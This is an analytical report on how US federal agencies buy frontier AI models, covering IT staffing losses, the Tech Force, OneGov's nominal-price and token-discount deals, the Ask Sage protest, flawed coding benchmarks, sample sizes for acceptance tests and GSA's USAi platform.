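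Losses across the federal IT workforce were much larger. Nearly 20,000 workers had left under the Trump administration by June 2026, a net loss of about 16,700 after new hires, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026). The Defense Department lost the most. Most of these workers had probably never evaluated an AI model, but AI purchases depend on ordinary IT staff who know where an agency keeps its records and which old systems a new product has to work with.

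When staff leave, agencies can also lose knowledge of past decisions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI in small business programmes, found that the Small Business Administration had published its first list of AI uses only in March 2026, although the requirements dated back to 2020. Officials could not work out why the agency had not published one earlier, and blamed poor records and turnover among the staff responsible.

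### The US Tech Force

In December 2025, OPM launched the US Tech Force to recruit about 1,000 technologists into government, mostly early in their careers and mostly for two years. OPM first aimed to hire all of them by the end of March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). OPM missed that target by a wide margin.

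OPM found candidates quickly, but getting them started took longer. By mid-April it had sent agencies the details of more than 700 people it had vetted, including 353 for software engineering and 201 for data science, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. In May, the programme's director, Kevin Hennecken, said it had made about 200 hires but only about 10 had started, as FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* reported. The number at work was still 10 in early June, when Trump ordered OPM to use the Tech Force to hire more cybersecurity staff, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*.

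Figures for later in June range from about 60 to 100. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said in FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) that about 500 engineers were working in agencies by 17 November. He thought the programme was "going really well", and a spokesperson said OPM would reach its goal. The 500 recruits are half of the first cohort and equal to about 3 percent of the net loss of IT staff.

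Officials have blamed the delays on old hiring procedures. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said that bringing new staff on board takes too long even after the Tech Force has found them. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security authorisation programme for cloud services, wrote in a post that federal law's preference for veterans had made hiring difficult. GSA temporarily placed him on leave after the post.

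Funding may slow hiring too. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, notes that OPM recruits and assesses the candidates but agencies have to find the money to pay them. The older Presidential Management Fellows program worked similarly, and in its last ten years about half of its finalists never got a federal job. LawAI suggests that Congress fund the Tech Force directly and that OPM match candidates to agencies, so that small agencies don't always lose candidates to famous ones.

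The Tech Force will probably do more to update the government's old computer systems than to improve its ability to judge AI. LawAI notes that the Tech Force's listed projects include implementing AI, building applications and modernising data, but not evaluating models. Eric Sidle, chief information officer at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, praised the candidates and said he would hire 50 to 100 of them if he could. He planned to have them work on modernisation. Good software engineers can learn to test models, but only if their agencies assign them to that work.

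Two-year terms suit some jobs better than others. Amy Gleason, who heads the U.S. DOGE Service (formerly the U.S. Digital Service), argued that people who have spent four years in government no longer bring a private-sector perspective, Federal News Network reported. This is a reasonable concern for AI, where knowledge dates quickly. But if a VA contract takes two years to award, a recruit who helps write the requirements in the first month could leave before the vendor delivers anything, so a permanent employee also has to know the reasons for those requirements.

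The programme also relies on companies that sell to the government. It had 37 corporate partners by June 2026, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. The partners provide training, nominate employees for temporary federal posts, and help recruits find private-sector jobs afterwards. Managers on loan take unpaid leave and may keep shares they have earned but not yet received. FedScoop says the Justice Department has approved this arrangement.

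This gives agencies access to people they could not otherwise afford, but it complicates purchasing. LawAI notes that conflict-of-interest rules bar federal employees from decisions that could unduly benefit them financially. A manager with unvested shares in OpenAI would probably have to stay out of a choice between OpenAI and Google, even though the agency would most want that manager's advice on such a choice.

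### What the government can pay

Federal News Network reported that most Tech Force recruits earn about $130,000 to $195,000. Smith (2025), in Fortune, gave a slightly higher range of $150,000 to $200,000 and noted that applicants need no degree or minimum experience. These are good salaries for people near the start of their careers, and many agencies would find it hard to justify paying more.

Frontier developers pay far more for the people who build and test their models. In 2025, Anthropic advertised many research engineering jobs at salaries of $300,000 or more, plus shares in the company. The upper end of the federal range is at most about two-thirds of that, not counting the shares. The comparison is imperfect because the Tech Force mostly recruits beginners, but an experienced engineer who moved to a federal job would usually take an even larger pay cut. The AI and Tech Talent Task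 Force said that the government "cannot match private sector compensation" for technical roles.

Low pay can't explain the whole shortage. Applications surged in 2023 even though the private sector paid better, and OPM had hundreds of approved Tech Force candidates waiting while agencies processed their paperwork. Most purchasing work requires statisticians, product managers and competent engineers, rather than people OpenAI would hire as researchers. The government can attract them if it hires promptly and gives them some reason to expect their jobs to last. Quirarte thought it would be "really hard" to hire more technology workers after the firings. Pay is a more serious obstacle to hiring the few people who can find a frontier model's less obvious failures.

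### Building tools in-house

The government also pays contractors for technical work. Kupor said that it spends about $750 billion a year on contractors, compared with about $300 billion on full-time employees, and that it had outsourced some technology work that it should do itself, Federal News Network reported. The spending figures cover everything from cleaning to fighter jets, so they are weak evidence about AI. Outsourcing still matters for buying AI, because an official who has built something with a frontier model is much better placed to judge someone else's product.

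The United Kingdom set up a team called the Incubator for AI in November 2023 to build AI tools inside government. One of them, Consult, sorts responses to public consultations by theme, a job that departments often pay contractors to do. In 2025 the UK government announced that Consult had produced nearly the same results as officials when it analysed more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. An outside evaluation would be more persuasive, because the government was assessing its own tool.

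A team like this makes a department a better buyer. Its engineers work with the models every day and learn where they fail, so they can tell when a vendor's demonstration avoids the hard cases. A department that has a working tool of its own can also turn down a bad offer. The UK still depends on frontier developers, because the Incubator builds applications around other companies' models. For example, Extract, which turns old planning documents into usable data, runs on Google's Gemini. The department has to pay for the model and test it again when Google changes it, but it controls the software around the model and could switch to a competitor's.

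US city governments are usually in a weaker position than either national government. Johnson, Silva, Leon and colleagues (2025) interviewed employees in seven cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that cities often acquire AI outside the conventional purchasing process. For instance, a department may buy a cheap subscription that falls below the threshold for competitive bidding. In such cases, even good technical reviewers can't help, because nobody asks them to look at the product. These few cities were willing to talk about AI, so others may well be less careful. Federal agencies can run into the same problem when AI arrives inside other software, as GSA's maintenance chatbot did.

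### Would a few shared experts be enough?

One could reply that this is too much to expect of agencies. They mostly choose among the same few frontier models, so it would be wasteful for each to employ its own testers. A central team could run the tests once, negotiate the price, write standard contract terms and advise agencies on anything unusual. It could also offer more interesting work than any single agency, which would make it easier to recruit good people.

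Evidence suggests that small teams can help many agencies. The U.S. Digital Service had just over 200 staff in 2024, and the AI and Tech Talent Task Force credited it with helping the Department of Veterans Affairs hire AI experts and the Department of Homeland Security set up three generative AI pilots. 18F, which rarely had many more than 100 technologists, averaged about 45 projects a year. Staff at all the agencies GAO selected said that they had to work out on their own how to buy AI, and that vetted contract terms, which a central team could provide, would help.

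Yet much of the knowledge that agencies lacked in GAO's cases was specific to one agency. A central expert could have told VA how to measure a model's accuracy, but not which mistakes in a claim do the most harm to veterans. People needed to know disaster relief to see that confusing two types of dwelling mattered. A visiting expert can get this knowledge from the staff if the agency has someone who understands the expert's questions and can act on the answers after the visit.

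The number of purchases is also a problem. A team that takes on 45 projects a year can rescue a few important ones, but it can't follow every AI contract from start to finish, because overseeing a vendor takes regular work over several years. A team busy with other projects would have been little help to the cybersecurity officials who had to wait for data scientists.

Relying on one team is risky too. A single decision at GSA closed 18F and removed a source of help for the whole government overnight. An agency with two engineers of its own would still have had them after the closure, though the wider cuts of 2025 also reached agencies' own technologists.

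How much an agency can rely on shared experts instead of its own therefore depends on what it is buying. An office that wants a chatbot to draft emails can probably manage with central tests, standard terms and a sensible manager to monitor spending. VA decides veterans' benefits and buys AI repeatedly, so it needs a permanent group of its own to write requirements, test products on real claims and remember why earlier products failed. It could still borrow a specialist in frontier models from a central team when needed.

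## What do one-dollar deals for frontier models give governments, and what do they cost later?

An agency with few experts of its own can still benefit from a central team that bargains for it. GSA has done this since April 2025 through OneGov, which negotiates government-wide technology deals directly with suppliers. In August 2025 OneGov expanded to frontier models, at prices so low that they were effectively free to agencies.

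### The first offers

On 6 August 2025, GSA announced that any federal agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for $1. Within about two weeks it also announced Anthropic's Claude for $1 and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. In September xAI offered Grok for 42 cents, which GSA (2025) called the lowest price and longest term so far. Perplexity later offered its AI search engine for 25 cents. Each price covered a whole agency, so an agency with 100,000 staff paid no more than a small one.

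The one-dollar offers limited agencies' access to the companies' more capable models. OpenAI included unlimited use of its advanced models for only 60 days. Agencies that wanted more could buy credits from the reseller that handled the orders, according to Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*. The Claude offer covered Anthropic's smaller and medium-sized models, Haiku and Sonnet, but not its most capable model, according to Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*.

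Google offered more features, which GSA listed as search across an agency's files, image and video generation, and ready-made AI agents. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using other software, without waiting for a person to prompt each step.

Federal News Network reported that 43 agencies had signed up by December 2025. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026) that agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026. By her count, those orders made the tools available to about 3.4 million people, whether or not they used them. OpenAI put its own users at more than a million, including state and local employees.

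### How GSA counts the savings

Most of the savings that GSA claims for OneGov come from the AI offers. GSA's *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year* claims $1.1 billion in savings for the program's first year. By September 2026, GSA was claiming $1.68 billion, about $1.4 billion of it from AI. In late October it raised the total to more than $1.8 billion and the AI portion to about $1.6 billion, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*.

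GSA calculates these savings by subtracting what the agency paid from the commercial list price and multiplying the difference by the quantity. Where it has no transaction data, it adds savings reported by the vendors, a spokesperson said in Washington Technology's *GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov* (2026). When the price is $1, almost the whole list price counts as a saving. GSA officials have described the savings as largely "cost avoidance", according to MeriTalk's *GSA Says OneGov Is Saving Hundreds of Millions*. Agencies avoided a bill they might otherwise have faced, but their budgets did not necessarily shrink.

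The true saving depends on what agencies would have bought without the offer. Suppose a product lists at $15 per user per month and an agency gets it for all 10,000 staff for $1. By GSA's method, the agency saves $1.8 million a year. If it would otherwise have bought 500 licences for a trial, it saves only $90,000. If it would have bought none, it saves nothing, though it may have gained a useful tool.

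GSA's $1.4 billion comes to $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees it said had access. Agencies probably would not have spent that much on chatbots for so many people. The total could also leave out some savings, because some agencies used OneGov prices as leverage in their own negotiations, Smeltzer said in Washington Technology's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (2026).

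GSA's forecasts deserve even more caution than its totals. A OneGov agreement with Microsoft included a free year of the Copilot assistant for some customers. In September 2025 GSA said the agreement could save $3.1 billion in its first year, according to Quartz's *Microsoft joins Google in offering billions in cloud discounts*. A year later GSA claimed little more than half that for all its OneGov deals combined.

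### Penetration pricing

Economists call this kind of very low entry price "penetration pricing." The seller gives up revenue at first, often taking a loss, and expects to earn it back from customers who stay.

A one-dollar deal lets an official order an AI product without finding money in the budget or persuading a sceptical finance office. Staff then begin to rely on the product. They save prompts that work, keep projects in it and write procedures around its features, while the IT department connects it to the agency's records. When the promotion ends and the seller asks for a higher price, the agency has to compare that price with a rival's price plus the cost of moving.

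A little arithmetic shows how much room this can give the seller. If a rival charges R a year, switching costs S once, and the agency plans T years ahead, it saves money by staying as long as its present supplier charges less than R + S/T a year. Say the rival charges $1 million a year, and retraining staff, rebuilding workflows and testing the new product would cost $3 million. Over two years, the present supplier could charge up to $2.5 million a year, two and a half times the rival's price, before the agency gained by leaving. (These numbers are invented.)

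Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, thinks most of the difficulty of switching away from models supplied under the OneGov deals is behavioural. An agency could technically move to another model, but its staff would have to give up habits built over months. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she said she "would weep" if she had to delete her own Claude account with its projects. Staff who lose a tool may also replace it without permission. FedScoop cited a Thomson Reuters survey in which 27 percent of government professionals reported using AI tools their organisation had not approved.

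US procurement regulations have long dealt with a similar tactic, "buying-in", in which a company bids below its expected costs and hopes to recover the loss through later changes to the contract or overpriced follow-on work. The regulations do not forbid low bids, but they advise officials to obtain a price commitment for as much of the programme as they can, for example by agreeing prices for later years at the start. The first OneGov deals did not set prices for later years. It is less clear whether the companies sold below cost, because they have not published what it costs them to serve agencies, and an employee who asks a few questions a week may cost very little.

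### The case for nominal prices

GSA mainly argues that cheap access lets agencies find out what they need. Laura Stanton, a senior official in its purchasing arm, said agencies could now test products that they previously couldn't afford or could have tried with only a few users. This fits GAO's review of 13 purchases, in which several agencies discovered too late that they had asked for the wrong thing. NASA's Geoffrey Sage said OneGov had been "tremendous" for proving value.

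The offers also came from several companies. An agency could run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini side by side for less than $3 and see which one handled its work best. A giveaway from a single supplier would have been riskier, because staff would have had nothing to compare it with. When the administration told agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology (Business Today, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, 2026), those with several products already had alternatives.

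Central bargaining has its own advantages. Before OneGov, agencies often negotiated separately for the same software and ended up with different prices and terms. GSA argues that the government can bargain as one buyer, using its more than $100 billion in annual IT spending as leverage. A small agency with no AI specialist then gets the same price as the largest department, and it also benefits from standard contract terms.

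None of this makes an agency a smart buyer. GSA can get a good price without knowing whether the product will help a particular office. A trial produces evidence only if someone designs it, records the results and has a standard to judge them by. But a year of low prices does give agencies time to do this work.

### The case against them

The most serious gap in the first deals was the lack of a public price for after the promotion. In August 2026, a month before three of the deals were due to end, agencies still had no public renewal price for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. FedScoop reported that Carahsoft's terms for Gemini required customers to renew at an unspecified price per user, and that ChatGPT's price was to depend on the number of users. In December 2025, Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said he expected vendors to use data from the promotion to justify their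 new prices. Such data would help agencies budget, but would also show vendors which agencies had come to depend on their products.

Tillipman argued that an agency's bargaining power "will not survive renewal", so it should secure its terms and its ability to leave while the product is still cheap. Her advice is sound, but few agencies could have followed it alone. They were ordering from a price list GSA had negotiated, and a $1 order gave them little leverage to demand a three-year price cap.

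Many smaller firms build products on other companies' models and have to pay for the tokens. Even if their product suits an agency better, they cannot match a price of $1 from the company that makes the model. Some may leave the federal market before the promotions end, and agencies would then have fewer alternatives at renewal.

Nominal prices also weaken the incentive to evaluate. A week of an engineer's time for testing costs thousands of dollars, and a manager may find it odd to spend that on a product that costs a dollar or less. But a low price doesn't reduce the harm that wrong answers could do, and OMB's testing rules for high-impact uses apply however little the agency pays. GSA also advises agencies to define a problem first and start with a small group of users.

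The deals can reverse that order. One supporter quoted by FedScoop expected agencies to consider what the market already offered as well as what they wanted, because this would be faster. FedScoop also reported that some current and former IT officials worried the deals ignored agencies' specific missions. Both could be right, because a standard product is much better suited to drafting emails than to deciding benefit claims.

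Some evidence suggests that a discount can lead to a much larger purchase. The Department of Transportation chose Google's Workspace office software under a five-year, $89 million contract after a OneGov discount. Google and Carahsoft executives told FedScoop that the discount had made the contract possible. The department planned to move another 50,000 employees to Workspace in 2026. In October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it intended to buy Claude models without competing bids, according to Nextgov reporting cited in The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). Neither purchase proves lock-in, because the departments may have preferred these products.

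### Ask Sage's protest

Ask Sage, a smaller company that sells generative AI services to government, challenged the deals at GAO, which hears complaints about federal contract awards. The company's chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, used to be the Air Force's chief software officer. Ask Sage filed protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals on 15 August 2025, and later filed a third against the Google deal.

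Ask Sage made several arguments, set out in Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025):

- A price of $1 broke the rules for commercial products, which require prices based on a catalogue or the market.
- The deals would cause lock-in and frustrate later competition.
- ChatGPT Enterprise lacked authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, and both products failed other security or export-control requirements.
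- GSA had gone through a reseller, although OneGov was meant to deal directly with manufacturers.

Chaillan also objected that nobody knew what the products would cost after the first year. He said the $1 price was misleading because agencies would have to pay regular fees for secure versions of the models. Ask Sage had a commercial interest in the outcome, but the question about later prices was fair, and agencies waited more than a year for the answer.

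GAO dismissed both protests on 18 December 2025 because of how GSA had arranged the deals, without deciding whether the protesters' claims were true (*Ask Sage, Inc*, 2025). Carahsoft already held a contract on GSA's schedule, a catalogue of products that agencies can order at pre-negotiated prices. GSA had added ChatGPT to that contract in June 2024, so it only had to revise the contract's price list to create the $1 offer. GAO reviews the award of contracts but generally not later changes to them, which it regards as contract administration.

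An exception applies to changes that go beyond the scope of the original contract, because the new work should then have been open to competition. Ask Sage tried to use this exception, but only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest can bring such a protest. Because Ask Sage sold its own products through the same Carahsoft contract, GAO treated it as a supplier to Carahsoft rather than a rival bidder, even though it competed with OpenAI for the same customers.

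Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) called the protests the only serious challenges to OneGov. In the same article, Chaillan accused the government of using "exploitative loopholes" to avoid proper competition. GAO dismissed the protests without finding that the deals were lawful. Still, the dismissal means that a small firm selling through a reseller has little chance of getting GAO to examine a nominal price offered through the same reseller's contract, however much that price hurts the firm.

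### From a dollar to a discount

OpenAI was the first to change its terms. On 10 September 2026 it and GSA announced a 27-month deal, starting on 1 October, that gives agencies 50 percent off tokens. The deal has no minimum order, and OpenAI waives its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). State, local and tribal governments get the same rate as federal agencies, including small cities that could not have negotiated it themselves. This extends eligibility to about 23 million public employees.

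Anthropic followed on 27 October with 40 percent off tokens and no minimum purchase. Google kept its nominal price but extended it for only a few months at a time. GSA's price list of 25 November 2026 shows two kinds of offer:

| Product | First OneGov price | Price in late November 2026 | Available until |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 per agency | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
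| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

The old ChatGPT subscriptions all ended on 30 September, regardless of when an agency had signed up, and did not renew automatically. OpenAI tells customers that each agency had to place and fund its own order to keep the service under the new deal. Agencies had learned the new rate only three weeks before the old subscriptions ended.

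Claude users had an easier change because Anthropic extended its old offer to 31 October, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. Agencies therefore had a few days when both offers were open. By then news reports described the old price as $1 per user, though Carahsoft had advertised it as $1 per organisation. Google's offer expired on Sunday 15 November, and an update the following Tuesday extended it to 28 February 2027, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. Gemini users probably noticed nothing, since the price stayed the same.

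There appears to be no public count of how many agencies reordered ChatGPT or Claude, how many let them lapse, or how many employees lost access. The switch was orderly on paper, but without those figures nobody outside GSA and the companies can tell how it went in practice. Agencies that stayed went from paying an almost fixed price to paying for usage, so some will presumably ration it.

The renewals partly support the critics. Prices rose sharply from $1, as penetration pricing predicts, and agencies had little time to prepare. But OpenAI and Anthropic are charging less than their commercial rates, so they have not yet used agencies' dependence to charge them more than other customers. Every agency also gets the same percentage off, which makes it harder to charge the most dependent ones more. And because neither deal has a minimum, an agency can split its work between the two companies.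 A harder test will come around the end of 2028, when both discounts expire within weeks of each other and staff will have had more than three years to get used to the tools.

### What a token discount costs in practice

An example with illustrative numbers shows the size of the change. An agency has 10,000 staff, and each month the model reads 1.6 million tokens and writes 0.4 million for each of them. The list prices are $4 per million tokens read (input) and $20 per million written (output).

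- Input: 10,000 × 1.6 million × $4 per million = $64,000 a month
- Output: 10,000 × 0.4 million × $20 per million = $80,000 a month
- Total at list price: $144,000 a month, or about $1.73 million a year
- After a 40 percent discount: about $1.04 million a year
- After a 50 percent discount: about $864,000 a year

At the 40 percent discount, this comes to $8.64 per employee per month. If an hour of an employee's time costs $50, ordinary chatbot use pays for itself by saving each employee about ten minutes a month.

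The calculation depends on the discount applying to ordinary list prices. GSA says OpenAI's discount covers token-based usage across ChatGPT models. For one of its cybersecurity products, OpenAI specifies 50 percent off "standard commercial pricing", and the same baseline very likely applies to the rest of its offer. But OpenAI limits the offer to "eligible first-party usage", and MeriTalk describes Anthropic's as covering "eligible" models. Before relying on the sums above, an agency should get the price list in writing and check which models qualify, whether secure government versions cost more, and whether the discount still applies when it buys through a cloud company.

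A percentage discount also leaves the supplier free to change the price. If an agency with a 40 percent discount moves to a new model with twice the list price, it pays 20 percent more per token than the old model's full price.

At standard rates, the agency in this example would pay OpenAI $1.73 million for tokens plus $1.8 million in licence fees. Under the new deal it pays $864,000, up from $1. GSA's method would probably still count this as a saving of about $2.7 million a year.

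AI agents can cost much more to use than chatbots because they repeatedly reread their instructions, files and earlier results. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and the agent reads 40,000 tokens and writes 1,000 at each step. The task uses 2 million input tokens, more than the average employee in the example uses in a month, and 50,000 output tokens. It costs $9 at list price, or $5.40 after a 40 percent discount.

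If 500 of the 10,000 staff each give agents five such tasks every working day, they will run 50,000 tasks in a month of 20 working days. Those tasks cost $270,000 a month, or $3.24 million a year. The agency's total annual bill rises from $1.04 million to nearly $4.3 million, with 5 percent of its staff accounting for about three-quarters of it. Agents now cost $540 a month for each of these employees, and must save each of them almost 11 hours of work a month to cover that cost. Developers often charge much less for text that the model has recently read, which could cut the bill considerably, but the agency would still have to forecast how many tasks its staff will run.

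Analysts have seen the same pattern in business. In FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, Tracy Woo of the research firm Forrester warned that a few "power users" can account for a disproportionate share of costs. The article also cited another research firm, Gartner, which criticised vendors for revealing too little about how they calculate and bill token use. An agency can set spending caps without any expertise in AI, but it needs an engineer to notice that an agent is rereading the same long file 50 times and could do the job for a fraction of the price.

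### Agreements in other countries

The United Kingdom has approached frontier developers mainly through memoranda of understanding. It signed one with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. Neither is legally binding. Under both, the companies explore uses of AI in public services with the government and cooperate with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which evaluates advanced models. OpenAI's memorandum also covers possible investment in data centres.

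The OneGov deals gave GSA a set price for a specific product, but little influence over how the developers behave. Under its memoranda, the UK has promises of cooperation on safety and investment that it cannot enforce in court, and no agreed price. A department that wants to use Claude or ChatGPT still has to buy it separately. This keeps the UK's options open and avoids a rush of staff onto one product, but it leaves small departments to negotiate prices alone.

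A memorandum can still give a company an early advantage. In January 2026 the UK government announced that Anthropic would help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, its main public website, starting with help for jobseekers. A developer that works with officials before a purchase learns what they need and can influence how they describe it. Training can have a similar effect, because people tend to prefer the tools they learned on. In July 2025 Google agreed to help train up to 100,000 British civil servants in digital skills and AI.

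Other countries have started with schools. In February 2025, Estonia agreed with OpenAI to provide a version of ChatGPT to secondary-school students, and that September Greece signed a memorandum with the company covering schools and start-ups. A school system that builds its lessons around one chatbot could find it as hard to switch as a federal agency would, and its teachers are even less likely to have an engineer who can test the alternatives.

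## Can an agency test a model before buying it and notice when it changes?

An agency could choose between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by comparing the test scores that developers usually publish when they release a model. Most of these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of marking the answers. Benchmarks are good at ruling out weak models but much worse at separating strong ones, as OpenAI found in 2026 when it audited two of the best-known programming benchmarks.

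### Two faulty benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified measures how well models repair software. Each of its 500 problems comes from a fault that programmers fixed in one of 12 public software projects. The model gets a description of the fault and the code from before the fix, and it solves the problem if its repair passes tests it can't see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the easier problems. The most common flaw was a hidden test that required a detail missing from the problem description. One test required a function with a particular name, so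 a correct repair that used another name failed. Three experts had checked every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Google's model produced the text of a fix when given only the problem's ID. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. The two defects make each other worse, because a model that has seen the answers can pass an unfair test that a better model fails.

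OpenAI recommended that developers switch to the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, then had to retract the advice. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review using AI agents flagged 200 of the tasks as broken, while human engineers flagged 249. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

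OpenAI has a stake in tests that rank its products, but these findings are more believable because they reflect badly on its own models and advice. Both benchmarks had thousands of expert users looking for faults. A little-known test in a vendor's brochure has probably had far less scrutiny.

A benefits office needs a model that reads medical letters correctly, and its staff would learn very little about that from even a perfect version of either benchmark. Developers also test a model under settings they choose, whereas an agency buys a product with added instructions, filters and documents, any of which can change the model's answers.

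### A sound acceptance test

An acceptance test shows whether a product does the buyer's own work well enough to pay for. Agencies can build one from their closed case files, which benchmark designers don't have and which have mostly never been on the internet. OpenAI's remedy for contaminated benchmarks is to have experts write new tasks in private, which is expensive. The benefits office can instead draw a random sample from last year's claims and remove the personal details.

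The office can't simply use last year's decisions as the answer key, because some of them were wrong. Two experienced caseworkers should label each claim independently, and a senior colleague should settle their disagreements. If the experts still can't agree, the test should accept either answer or leave the claim out. Otherwise, the office will repeat SWE-bench's mistake of penalising good answers that differ from the key.

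The office also has to agree on the scoring before anyone sees a model's answers. It might count a clumsy explanation as correct, a missing document as an ordinary error and a wrong deadline as a serious one. It then tests every candidate model on the same claims, set up as staff would use it, and keeps the answer key from the vendor, in line with M-25-22.

After the purchase, the office repeats the test whenever the vendor announces a new version. It should also run the test at regular intervals, since the vendor can change filters or instructions without changing the model's name.

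### How many cases it takes

Suppose the chatbot gets 90 percent of claims right, and the office wants to know if an update has reduced that to 85 percent. On 100,000 claims a year, the fall would mean 5,000 more errors. A common formula gives the number of cases needed for each version:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the old accuracy and p₂ is the new one. If accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the result is 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 cases per version.

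The 1.96 corresponds to a "5% level", which means that if the two versions are equally accurate, luck will still produce a difference big enough to count as a change in about 5 percent of tests. The 0.84 corresponds to "80% power", which means that if accuracy has fallen to 85 percent, the test will detect the drop four times out of five. With only 100 cases per version, it would detect the drop about one time in five.

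The figure of 680 assumes a separate sample for each version. The office needs fewer cases if it runs both versions on the same ones, because a hard claim is then hard for both. If the new version gets 8 percent of all the claims wrong that the old one got right, and corrects the old one's errors on another 3 percent, about 340 shared cases are enough. But the vendor's computers then receive the same questions repeatedly, so the office should replace some of the questions each time.

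Labelling is the main expense. If two caseworkers each spend 15 minutes on every claim, labelling 680 claims takes 340 hours of staff time and costs $17,000 at $50 an hour. Running a model on all 680 would cost about $34 at the illustrative token prices used earlier, assuming 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per claim. Later rounds cost much less because the office can reuse most of the labels.

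Rare errors need far larger samples. The table uses the same formula, level and power.

| Change to detect | Cases per version |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls from 90% to 80% | about 200 |
| Accuracy falls from 90% to 85% | about 680 |
| Serious errors rise from 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
| Serious errors rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |

If a model makes a serious error in one claim in 1,000, a test with 680 claims has about an even chance of containing no serious errors. A clean result would therefore be poor evidence that the model is safe.

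No office will label 23,500 claims by hand, but software can check for some errors automatically, for example by comparing the deadline in the chatbot's answer with the one in the claims system. The office can also focus its tests on situations where the chatbot tends to make mistakes. If wrong deadlines are rare overall but occur in 5 percent of claims with an extension, testing about 430 such claims per version would be enough to detect a rise to 10 percent. This works only for problems staff already know about, so they also have to keep reviewing real answers once the chatbot is in use.

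Frequent updates also make false alarms more likely. An office that tests ten harmless updates has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one difference, up or down, that isn't real. It should therefore confirm a bad result on new test cases before confronting the vendor.

### What USAi offers

USAi, GSA's platform for comparing models, opened in August 2025 with models from four companies, as FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies* reported. In late November 2026, USAi's *API Documentation* listed 27 models: ten each from OpenAI and Anthropic, three each from Google and xAI, and one from Meta. Not every agency can use all of them. The list includes several generations of the same product, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.5, so an agency can compare old and new versions on the same day.

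Employees can use a chatbot with a choice of models, and programmers can connect their own software to the models directly. Managers get a console that tracks use and costs and compares models on performance, safety and suitability for particular tasks. FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025) says the console also lets agencies create their own tests. An engineer could send the benefits office's 680 claims through the direct connection in about four minutes at the permitted three requests a second.

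GSA tests each model before adding it to USAi. FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025) describes three evaluations: a safety test (for instance, whether the model produces hate speech), a test of how well it answers questions, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. USAi's own review teams assess the safety results. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, said GSA also shows users which models have the highest and lowest bias scores.

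A result on USAi may not carry over to the product an agency buys. GSA gives its chatbot standing instructions, including that it is not an expert in government policy and should avoid polarising topics. Software connected directly to the models doesn't get these instructions. The OpenAI and xAI models on that connection pass through a Microsoft content filter, while those from Google, Anthropic and Meta have only their developers' safeguards. A comparison between GPT and Claude there therefore partly measures the effect of Microsoft's filter. An agency that chooses ChatGPT Enterprise after a trial on USAi should repeat its test on that product.

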